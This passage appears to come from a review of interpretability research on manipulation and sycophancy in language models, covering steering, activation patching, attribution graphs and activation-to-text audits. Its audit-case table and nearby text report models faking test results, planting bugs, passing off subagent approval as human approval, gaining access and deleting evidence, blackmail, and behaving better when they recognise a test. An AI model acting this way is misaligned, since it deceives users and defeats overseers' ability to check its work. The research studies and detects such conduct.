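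Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also subtracted three Qwen features together. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but subtracting all three sometimes produced text with the usual sentence structure and meaningless codes in place of content. By a strict count, 7 of 72 replies contained such codes, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers used random directions that distorted the activations equally. Five other sets of three features produced no codes in 360 replies, though they did other damage.

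One feature can evidently substitute for another, which is the usual weakness of removal tests. This may explain why the lies persisted in *The Secret Agenda*, since turning down one deception feature may have left others that produced the same effect.

Ronge and colleagues were similarly cautious after trying to replicate Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1 with public SAEs. They could extract features and steer with them, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, strength and context, and features on similar themes were hard to tell apart. Nothing in SAE training prevents near-duplicates, so a dictionary might contain several features that all seem to represent "pressure" but behave differently when switched on. The replication depends on different models learning similar features, so its failures may be weaker evidence about Claude than about Llama.

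### Choosing features with fewer side effects

Some of this unreliability may be predictable. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured the effects of 300 features in each of four models, from the tiny Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B. For each context, Duan recorded how steering changed the scores of all possible next tokens, a list written Δ, and defined stability as

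average of |cos(Δ in one context, average Δ over all contexts)|

A cosine of 0 means the two changes are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. A second measure, collateral spread, was the number of features in a later layer that changed noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

Duan then predicted both measures from statistics available without steering, such as how close a feature's direction lies to its neighbours. The predictions beat simpler ones based only on how often or how strongly a feature is active. When Duan used them to pick unseen features and tested these on new text, the results varied by model:

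| Model | Features predicted to be clean, compared with those predicted to be messy |
|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | More stable, with less collateral spread |
| Pythia-70M | More stable |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Less collateral spread |
| Gemma-2-2B | Partial benefit, on collateral spread only |

An auditor could use such a screen to discard features with unstable effects before running expensive tests. The screen would not show whether the labels are accurate, since a feature can have a stable effect unrelated to its label. The stability score also doesn't depend on the sign of the cosine, so a feature that made false deadlines more likely for one saver and less likely for another could count as perfectly stable.

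### Can SAEs steer well after all?

Much of the pessimism about SAE steering comes from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark from which Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines steered better than SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. In their tests on Gemma-2-9B, selected SAE features came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. But telling the model in a prompt to include the target concept still worked better than steering.

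The two studies differ mainly in how they chose and named the features. Wu and colleagues used existing labels written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. They matched features to tags by checking whether a feature was active on most posts with a tag and few without it, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, while Wu and colleagues used one strength for all of them.

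Better labels explain only part of the improvement. Some of it comes from choosing better features, since those chosen by the new procedure steered better than random ones even when both kept their old labels. The simpler tags also seem to have made the task easier, because prompting improved as well. The two papers are therefore largely compatible, since a carefully chosen feature can steer quite well even though a typical feature with an automatic label steers poorly.

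The new evidence mostly concerns topics, such as baseball or cooking, rather than behaviours. AxBench uses a language model to rate each reply on fluency, instruction-following and whether it naturally includes the concept. For the concept "manipulation", a fluent paragraph about how salespeople manipulate customers could get full marks even if the reply itself was not manipulative.

The matching procedure could still be useful for the saver's chatbot if researchers replaced the forum tags with labels for manipulative acts. The labelled replies would have to include every kind of sentence in the two-by-two table, as well as genuine deadlines. If every manipulative reply also mentioned manipulation, the procedure could again select a topic feature.

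## Tracing the pathway behind sycophantic answers

Researchers have come closer to finding the full mechanism for sycophancy than for any other behaviour related to manipulation. In the usual experiment, a user states a wrong answer to a factual question and the model switches to it from the right one. A single answer letter shows whether the model switched, and the same question without the user's opinion provides a close comparison. An appeal to guilt is harder to study this way because no single token identifies it.

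Giving in to a user counts as manipulation only on some definitions. Suppose the saver says that the risky fund has never lost money, which is false, and the chatbot agrees. This meets El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, because the chatbot has misrepresented information in a way likely to harm the saver's decision. But the saver already held the belief, so the chatbot may not have been trying to change anything. A definition based on a hidden objective would cover the reply only if the chatbot agreed in order to gain something, such as a sale or the saver's approval.

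Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models give sycophantic answers to win the user's approval. They gave four leading models, including Claude Opus 5, questions in which the user endorsed a wrong answer. They told the model either that the user would see its reply or that only a private grader would. The user's claim shifted the answers by about the same amount either way. This is evidence against approval as the motive, but the researchers also told the model every time that only correctness counted towards its score, which may have hidden a difference. The result is in some tension with the addressivity experiments of Sun and colleagues, where steering with features related to addressing someone changed how sycophantic the assistants were.

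Sycophancy also does not come mainly from training on people's preferences, according to Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three open models after each stage of training, using three sycophancy benchmarks. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Three of those four involved OLMo 3 7B, where Fel and colleagues also saw sycophancy rise at this stage.

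### Agreement and praise have separate directions

Sycophancy includes agreeing with a user's errors and giving undeserved praise, and a model can do one without the other. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared both with genuine agreement, where the user's claim is true. In one of their examples, a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model calls the user brilliant and repeats the wrong answer. They used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. They independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether there was praise, then computed a direction for each behaviour by subtracting average activations.

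The directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical in the early layers of Qwen3-30B, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Their similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2 throughout.

Steering with the directions also changed each behaviour separately. The table gives the average change over all layers, in percentage points. The researchers subtracted the direction for genuine agreement because the models already agreed with nearly every true claim, and they added the other two.

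| Model | Direction | Change in the target behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The separation was still visible on questions about common misconceptions, but weaker. The examples of praise are less natural than the examples of agreement, because the researchers inserted the compliments into the replies. The two kinds of agreement also differ in whether the user is right, so their directions may partly encode whether the claim is true.

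If even sycophancy has separable parts, a single feature for all manipulation seems unlikely, and successful steering would not prove that one exists. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour in the mix, which helps explain why a persona vector can raise praise and agreement together. An auditor could build one direction from examples of false deadlines, guilt and flattery, find that subtracting it reduces all three, and wrongly infer a common cause. A better test would be to compute a direction for each tactic and remove them one at a time.

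### Activation patching, step by step

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account of how a model comes to agree with an error. In its example, the model correctly answers a multiple-choice question with D, helium, but switches to B, hydrogen, when the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)". Both prompts end with the opening words of the model's reply, so the next token is its answer.

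Activation patching finds where the opinion takes effect:

1. Run the plain prompt and save the last token's activation at every layer.
2. Run the prompt with the opinion and measure how strongly the model prefers D to B.
3. Run it again, but at one layer replace the last token's activation with the saved one. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure the preference again, then repeat for the other layers.

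Let Δ be the model's score for D minus its score for B. The effect of the patch is

recovery = (Δ patched − Δ with opinion) / (Δ plain − Δ with opinion)

For example, if Δ is 4 for the plain prompt, −2 with the opinion and 1 after the patch, recovery is 3/6, or 0.5. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change Δ, and a recovery of 1 means it restored the original preference.

Patching alone would not separate the effect of the user's opinion from the ordinary process of choosing a letter. The researchers therefore wrote a third prompt with no opinion and swapped two of its labels so that helium became B. The model's answer again changed from D to B, but this time B was correct. Any layer that matters only when the prompt contains an opinion must be doing something other than choosing the letter.

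In Llama-3.1-8B, recovery for the swapped labels stayed near zero through layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. Recovery for the opinion began to rise around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

Earlier work had missed this step. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) located the turning point in the same model at about layer 19. The paper relied partly on the logit lens, which converts the activation at each layer directly into scores for the possible answers, so it cannot detect a signal that later layers have yet to turn into an answer.

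### From the user's opinion to the model's answer

The next question is which components carry the opinion. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head gives every earlier token a weight, then copies information from the tokens with the largest weights to the current one. Chen and colleagues patched the heads one at a time and found two groups, which suggest a simple algorithm:

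1. **Register the opinion.** Early "opinion heads" write a signal at the last token that identifies the user's preferred answer.
2. **Retrieve an answer.** Later heads fetch an answer from the options. The signal biases them towards the user's choice.

The opinion heads mattered only for the opinion, while the later heads also mattered for the swapped labels. Probe results were consistent with this. The user's answer was easy to read from the opinion heads, and the later heads encoded the answer the model went on to give.

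The researchers then patched the strongest opinion heads at the same time, using questions on which the model had always given in. They also removed heads one at a time by setting each head's output to zero.

| Model | Opinion heads patched | Sycophantic answers left | Largest gain in accuracy under pressure from removing one head | Largest loss of accuracy on plain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
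| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 13.5% | 44% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 18.6% | 16.0% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10 | 23.0% | 17.8% | 5.3% |

The model's reply begins with the same words as the user's opinion, so the heads might just copy whatever followed those words in the opinion. To rule this out, the researchers had the user describe the wrong answer without naming it, for example as "the lightest and most abundant element". In Llama, eight of the ten strongest heads were the same as before. Eight also matched when the questions had no lettered options, and when the user objected only after the model had answered.

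The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's answer rather than the answer itself. Moving an opinion head's output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as moving a later head's output did.

A vaguer objection works differently. When the user simply asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten strongest heads in Llama matched. Several of the others encoded the model's original, correct answer, and patching them helped to restore it, so Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress that answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that the heads most predictive of sycophancy in Gemma-3 attended mainly to the later part of the conversation, after the user had objected. Intervening on the opinion heads might therefore stop the chatbot from adopting a saver's stated error but not from backing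 down when the saver merely sounds doubtful.

The mechanism exists before a model is trained to be an assistant. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads in Llama were also among the strongest in its base version, but their effect more than doubled with later training, while the heads that retrieve answers barely changed. This fits Yang and colleagues' conclusion that sycophancy starts early in training.

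Chen and colleagues analysed only questions on which the model gave in, so they cannot explain why it resists the same kind of opinion on others. They show that the opinion arrives before the answer and affects it, but they do not show how the pointer changes what the later heads attend to. The models had between seven and nine billion parameters, and the test was a factual question with one stated opinion. It is unknown whether the same heads matter in a long conversation about a saver's plans.

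### Does the model register the error?

A chatbot that agrees with a claim it represents as false is closer to deception than one that is mistaken. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models register the user's error. In twelve open models, the heads that responded most to the difference between a user's true and false opinions largely overlapped with those that distinguished true statements from false ones. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on isolated facts hardly changed (69% to 70%).

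This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who reduced sycophancy by removing heads. Chen and colleagues suggest that Pandey's heads reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion, because he found them by comparing true opinions with false ones. If so, both results could be right, with one set of heads bringing in the user's answer and another signalling that it is wrong. Removing each set separately, and then both, from the same model would test this. The evidence for Pandey's account is also less direct in large models, where silencing the shared heads no longer showed that they were necessary.

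Shapira and colleagues question whether the pathway is specific to users. They looked for weights that support sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Setting a weight *w* to zero changes the penalty ℓ on a sycophantic reply by roughly −*w* ∂ℓ/∂*w*. A large positive value means the reply should become less likely. After excluding the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, they removed the 1,000 with the highest values in each model.

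Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and phrasings, and general performance held up. But the models also became less willing to accept correct information from experts, reference works and software tools. When the researchers selected 1,000 weights using only examples with reliable sources, about a third matched the original selection. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so sycophancy and the acceptance of reliable information share a substantial number of these weights, but far from all.

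Commercial models show a similar pattern. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a credible source, those rates rose to 27% and 98%. A bank that chose or edited a model for low sycophancy might end up with a chatbot that ignores a saver who points out a real mistake. Shapira and colleagues also found no consistent sign that the same weights support excessive praise of users' work or validation of their moral views. This agrees with Vennemeyer and colleagues' separation of the behaviours.

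### Attribution graphs and reasoning backwards

Patching shows which components matter but gives no description of what they compute. An attribution graph tries to supply one, by starting from a single output and mapping the intermediate steps that led to it. For the helium question, it would start from the model's "B" and work back towards the user's opinion. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The method has five steps:

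1. Train a substitute for the model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process tokens separately. The substitute is made of features, like a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input.
2. Run the prompt through the substitute, using the original model's attention weights. Add error terms for whatever the substitute gets wrong.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
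4. Delete weak connections and group features with related meanings.
5. Suppress each group in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), holding attention and the other nonlinear operations fixed makes the model linear around that one prompt. Each source then contributes its value multiplied by the strength of its connection. Suppose a feature for "the user chose B" has a value of 3 and a connection of 2 to "say B", and a feature for helium has a value of 4 and a connection of −0.5. The first contributes 6 and the second −2, for a total of 4.

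In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, the model had to calculate cos(23423), which it cannot do directly, and multiply the result by 5. The user claimed to have done the problem by hand and got 4. The graph indicated that the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote down 0.8 as if it had calculated the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or the division made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model produced working that led to the new one. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, it did the calculation and reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

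Here the model never had a right answer to abandon. This is arguably closer to manipulation than simple agreement is, because the user receives what looks like an independent check. If a saver guessed a fund's future value and a chatbot invented a calculation to match, the saver would have a false reason to feel confident.

The graph does not show why the model used the user's answer at all. Features related to sycophancy might be responsible, but the method copies the attention weights without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues also chose a prompt for which they had a clear guess, and they estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) has since applied circuit tracing to selected tokens of written reasoning to detect when it misrepresents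 how a model reached its answer.

### The model as the target of persuasion

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, did trace what redirects a model's attention, in a setting where the model reads persuasive text instead of writing it. They gave models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families factual questions with four options. Before the options came either a neutral sentence or a passage that argued for a wrong one by appealing to logic, credibility or emotion. The researchers patched activations on questions where the passage had changed the model's answer, and traced the pathway back from that answer:

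- **Decision heads** in the middle layers copy whichever option they attend to. In Llama 3, a single head in layer 17 had the largest effect. Restoring only its attention weights raised the probability of the correct option by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 47 for restoring its whole output.
- **A routing direction**, *u*, largely determines where those heads attend. An option's attention score is roughly *c*(*u · h*), where *h* is the activation at that option and *c* is positive and the same for all four. The option with the highest *u · h* gets the most attention, and artificially raising an option's value made the model choose it more often.
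- **Earlier heads** attend to keywords in the passage, such as "Nigeria" when that is the wrong answer it promotes, and change the value of *u · h* at the options.

This supplies a link that Chen and colleagues did not establish, but the signal is at a different position in the text. Persuasive passages changed the activations at the options, whereas a user's opinion acted at the last token. The order of the text may explain some of the difference. The activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so a passage placed before the options can change the activations there, but an objection made after the model has answered cannot.

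The researchers also trained a small correction to the decision heads. It raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model, and preserved about 95% of the answers that were correct without persuasion. In a second task, the model chose between web documents, one of which had an added instruction telling the model to favour that document. The correction made the model choose the altered document less often, but preserved only 68–82% of its choices when no document was altered. Both tasks were multiple choice, so the same pathway may not explain how a model yields to persuasion in an open conversation.

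Making a model harder to persuade would not necessarily make it less manipulative, because reading a false deadline and inventing one are different tasks. The pathway is not evidence of how manipulation works on people either. A passage might sway a person by making them anxious but sway a model by raising the score of one option, so the same change of answer would not imply a shared mechanism. The models also had nothing at stake, whereas a saver may be tired, worried about money or short of time.

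The same gap affects *CogManip* and the other experiments in which a model stood in for the user. If simulated users respond to keywords as these models did, a chatbot could learn to influence them with wording that has little effect on a person. A tactic that works on people, such as wearing someone down over an evening, could also fail on simulated users.

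## Translating activations into words to look for hidden aims

Two chatbots could have different reasons for telling the saver, in the same words, that the risky fund closes at midnight. One confuses it with another fund that does close that night. The other represents that the fund stays open, that the bank earns a commission on it and that savers decide faster under a deadline.

Some definitions of manipulation require a hidden objective, so they would cover only the chatbot with the sales aim. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition could cover both chatbots. Under either kind of definition, the aim affects the remedy. Better data would correct the confused chatbot, but the one with the sales aim might respond to a ban on false deadlines by appealing to guilt instead.

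A chatbot can leave a hidden aim out of its reply and any reasoning it writes beforehand, so the text may never reveal it. Researchers can search the activations with probes, but only after deciding what to look for. Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 turn activations into words, so an auditor can start reading without a hypothesis.

### Training a natural language autoencoder

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, adapt two copies of the model they want to study. The verbaliser receives a single activation and writes a short explanation of it. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation:

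*h* → explanation → *ĥ*

If *ĥ* is close to *h*, the explanation must have carried much of the information in *h*. Training has four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would probably use to predict the next words.
2. The verbaliser learns to produce these lists from the activation at each snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
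3. The verbaliser writes its own explanations of new activations, and the researchers measure the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² for each.
4. They adjust the verbaliser to make explanations with small errors more likely, and adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error further. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the writing style it learned in step 2.

Nothing in the error requires readable English. In early experiments without step 2, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved.

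The final score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the autoencoder's error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If the autoencoder's error is 0.15 and guessing the average gives an error of 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, up from 0.3 or 0.4 after step 2.

Researchers had already trained language models to describe activations. In LatentQA, Pan and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about activations from conversations in which an earlier instruction determined the right answer. Choi and colleagues trained similar decoders to describe a model's assumptions about users. These methods need training questions with known answers, and the question itself can prompt a guess. A decoder asked whether the chatbot is trying to hurry the saver might answer yes because salespeople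 often hurry customers. The autoencoder gets no question, so a mention of hurrying would be somewhat better evidence.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The explanations referred to that language long before the reply began, as though the model had taken the user for a foreign speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language.

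Another case is closer to deception. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The explanations described an answer the model had worked out before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. In the saver's case, a reference to hurrying would likewise suggest a plan only if it came before the word "midnight".

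The researchers also tested whether the explanations help uncover a planted aim. Marks and colleagues had trained a model on invented research about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score replies during training. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this from users. An auditing agent, itself a language model, had to discover the common cause of these habits.

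Agents with the autoencoder could do this without seeing the training data. The researchers had not reliably achieved this with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe and found explanations linking the chocolate to known biases in reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected these habits.

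The autoencoder gave no advantage to agents that could search the documents containing the invented research, because they found it almost immediately anyway. It also did not help agents find significantly more of the habits. The results depended on the layer, and descriptions from an autoencoder trained at a later layer included particular biases but never reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, after deciding the old rules undervalued it.

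The verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights also encoded the invented research. Some of what it wrote could have come from those weights rather than the activation. Running the same verbaliser on activations from an ordinary version of the model would help distinguish the two sources.

### Words that a model is disposed to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid this difficulty because their method has no second language model. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, refines the logit lens. It corrects for what later layers usually do to an activation before converting it into word scores:

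*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*

word scores = *W* · norm(*Jh*)

The derivative measures how a small change in *h* would shift the last layer's activation, at the same token or a later one. Averaging over 1,000 prompts removes most of the effects specific to one prompt and leaves the model's general tendency to say something. Norm rescales the result, and *W* is the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens. The output is a ranked list of words for each token and layer.

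Many of the top words appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. Gurnee and colleagues argue that these words belong to a small set of representations that the model can report, control on request and use in multi-step reasoning. They compare this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain which information people can consciously access, but take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a walkthrough that reproduces a small example on an open model, also says the results do not settle that question.

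The words found by the J-lens can differ greatly from the text the model writes. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then started its reply with the option it had rejected. The model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases, while "BUT" ranked high in the J-lens. A saver reading a similar argument for the risky fund would see no sign of the objection.

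The J-lens also supports part of the auditing result. In a model with the same planted objective, "reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words on every type of prompt tested, including plain arithmetic. They never appeared in a comparison model without the objective.

### Cases from the audits

Anthropic has reported several cases in which these tools revealed signs of concealment or deception that did not appear in the model's text. Some come from its system cards, which are published reports on a model's tests and risks. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) summarises two of the cases involving newer models.

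| Model and scenario | Signal in the activations | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 ignores fabricated search results about Anthropic and invents more favourable ones | "fake", "injection", "fraud" | An AI auditor playing the user |
| Opus 4.6 fails to find a software bug, plants one and plans to present it as a discovery | "panic", then "fake" | The user of an internal coding session |
| Opus 4.6 edits a performance score instead of improving the system | "manipulation", "realistic" | Whoever relies on the score |
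| Opus 4.6 has a subagent approve its action and presents this as human approval | "fake", "fraud" | An approval check |
| Claude Mythos Preview uses a forbidden macro and adds a label claiming that it used none | An explanation that calls the label a trick | A grader the model presumed was there |
| An early Mythos Preview gains extra access to a system and deletes the evidence | An explanation that mentions avoiding detection | Whoever monitors the system |
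| Opus 4.8 appears to reason about a grader that the prompt never mentions | Explanations that refer to grading | A presumed grader |
| Sonnet 4.5 plays the email assistant in the blackmail scenario | "leverage", "blackmail", "threat" | A fictional executive |

Most of these cases involve deception or concealment, and none involved an attempt to manipulate a real customer. Anthropic built the tools, trained the models and chose the examples, so the table does not show how often such signals appear.

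Of the scenarios in this group, the researchers described an intervention only for the blackmail one. They removed the J-lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. Recognising the test had evidently restrained the model in some runs. This is a risk for audits of manipulation, since a chatbot that recognises a bank's test might invent deadlines only when talking to real savers. The experiment does not show that "leverage" caused the blackmail, because the researchers did not alter the direction for that word.

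A training experiment by Gurnee and colleagues was closer to the saver's case. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to mislead the user, for example by overstating legal risks to earn a larger fee. Beforehand, they had trained one copy of the model to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work with a question, but nobody interrupted it during the test.

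A language model scored each reply from 0, for refusing and telling the user about the instruction, to 1, for openly promoting the hidden agenda. The average was 0.38 for the original model and 0.05 for the trained one. Removing 63 J-lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.23 and the original model's to 0.48. These representations seem to reduce deceptive sales talk to some extent. However, the researchers supplied the instructions, and the experiment did not measure whether the replies would have misled anybody.

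### Fluent explanations can be false

The verbaliser's descriptions often contain made-up details. A description may correctly give a text's subject as Korean history but include a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims against the original text and found that broad themes were right more often than details, and that claims recurring at several tokens were more reliable. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming any hypothesis by another method.

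An auditor can check a claim about the saver's message this way, but not a claim that the chatbot wants to hurry the saver. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training score cannot be used to check claims about purpose either. They imagine an explanation that mentions words like "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might identify the activation from the mention of those words alone, in which case a false account of the purpose would score as well as a true one.

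*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar result for an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The study used the reconstructor to judge which of two explanations fitted an activation better. The activation's own explanation beat those of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against versions of itself with a single false claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", it won only 60% of the time, which was not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The false claims were about the conversation, and such claims are the easiest to check, so the study does not show how well the reconstructor would detect false claims about a model's aims.

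More training on the same objective may not fix the problem. Bazzani and Mossing found that some kinds of useful information became rarer in the explanations as training continued, even though reconstruction improved. A short period of training that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones made such claims more accurate. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately against the activation, but its standard does not cover whether the explanation describes what the model goes on to compute.

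Interventions are a stronger check. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and did not mention the reward. The researchers edited the explanation to describe a penalty for even numbers, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and steering with a random direction had less effect.

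This partly answers the objection, because it links the explanation's content to the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld point out that the edit might work like a new instruction, so the original state may not have been a belief about rewards. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

They made a similar argument about whether models recognise tests. Signs of this appeared in the explanations more often during tests than in ordinary use. They also rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model, and tended to fall when the prompts were made more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same pattern would appear if the model were representing the prompts' artificial wording. For the saver's chatbot, an explanation that mentioned "pressure to buy" could likewise reflect a brisk sales style.

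### A represented aim may not be the one that drives the reply

Even a correct explanation can describe an idea the model does not act on. In the blackmail scenario, words for blackmail ranked high before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, yet the unaltered model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. Refusing to blackmail someone probably requires representing blackmail. Similarly, a chatbot might represent a false deadline while deciding not to use one.

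Similar caution applies to another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, which examined a model that had read documents about cheating on programming tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared at the start of its answers to ordinary coding requests, even before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. The words may have reflected a tendency to cheat, but they could not show that a particular answer was dishonest.

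The words also don't show who is doing what to whom. "Manipulation" in the table refers to falsified numbers. In a separate run of the blackmail scenario, an explanation of Opus 4.6's activations described a scene "designed to manipulate me", which makes the model the target. Like the label of a sparse autoencoder feature, a word can refer to a topic without indicating an act.

Bazzani and Mossing tested directly whether explanations reveal the cause of an error. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge then had to tell from the explanation alone whether the mark had caused the error. The judge's performance improved early in the autoencoder's training, but neither more training nor a better design improved it further.

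*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a broader test, in which an AI agent predicts how a model would respond to a changed prompt. The agent sees the original transcript and can use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a decoder that answers questions. According to Bazzani and Mossing, none of these tools made the agent's predictions better than they were with the transcript alone. The test excluded steering and activation patching. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) argues that activation-based methods are still useful for finding the representations through which a change takes effect.

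These results bear on the test of intent that Carroll and colleagues review, which requires that a system foresaw the result of its action and benefits from it. An explanation could give a first hint of foresight. Suppose that, before the chatbot writes "midnight", explanations at several tokens mention that a deadline will make the saver act. Researchers could edit these explanations so that the deadline makes no difference to the saver, then steer the chatbot as in the experiment with odd numbers. They could also remove the commission from the prompt. If false deadlines became rarer in both cases, and steering in random directions had little effect, the evidence for a sales plan would be much stronger.

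Finding no such explanation would not rule out a hidden aim. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised behaviour may bypass the representations that the J-lens reads, and that the lens may miss concepts without a one-token name, which could include "false urgency". The autoencoder reads one layer and generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so researchers can examine only parts of a long conversation.

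## A trial that varied an internal direction and measured its users

Steering experiments usually examine the model's text but not its effect on readers. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) also measured that effect in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, steered an open model to be warmer or colder and had thousands of people talk to it. They randomly assigned how strongly each person's model was steered, so the steering should explain any systematic difference between the groups.

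The team varied how relationship-seeking the model was, rather than how manipulative it was. A relationship-seeking model jokes, simulates emotion, claims to have had experiences, gradually discloses more about itself and shows an interest in the user. A relationship-avoiding model is cold and formal. The first might tell the saver how much it had looked forward to their chat, while the second would only list the funds' charges.

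### Training the vector

The researchers trained the vector for its effect on the model's output, using bidirectional preference optimisation, rather than subtracting the average activation of cold replies from that of warm ones. Three language models wrote 5,510 test cases, each with a warm and a cold response to the same prompt. Another model graded the cases, and the researchers kept 89% of them. Splitting the longer conversations at each reply gave about 16,000 examples.

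For each example, the training procedure sets *d* to +1 or −1 at random and adds *dv* to the activations *h* at one layer. It then measures how much this changes the probability of each reply:

gain(reply) = log [p(reply | *h* + *dv*) / p(reply | *h*)]

loss = −log σ(*βd*[gain(warm) − gain(cold)])

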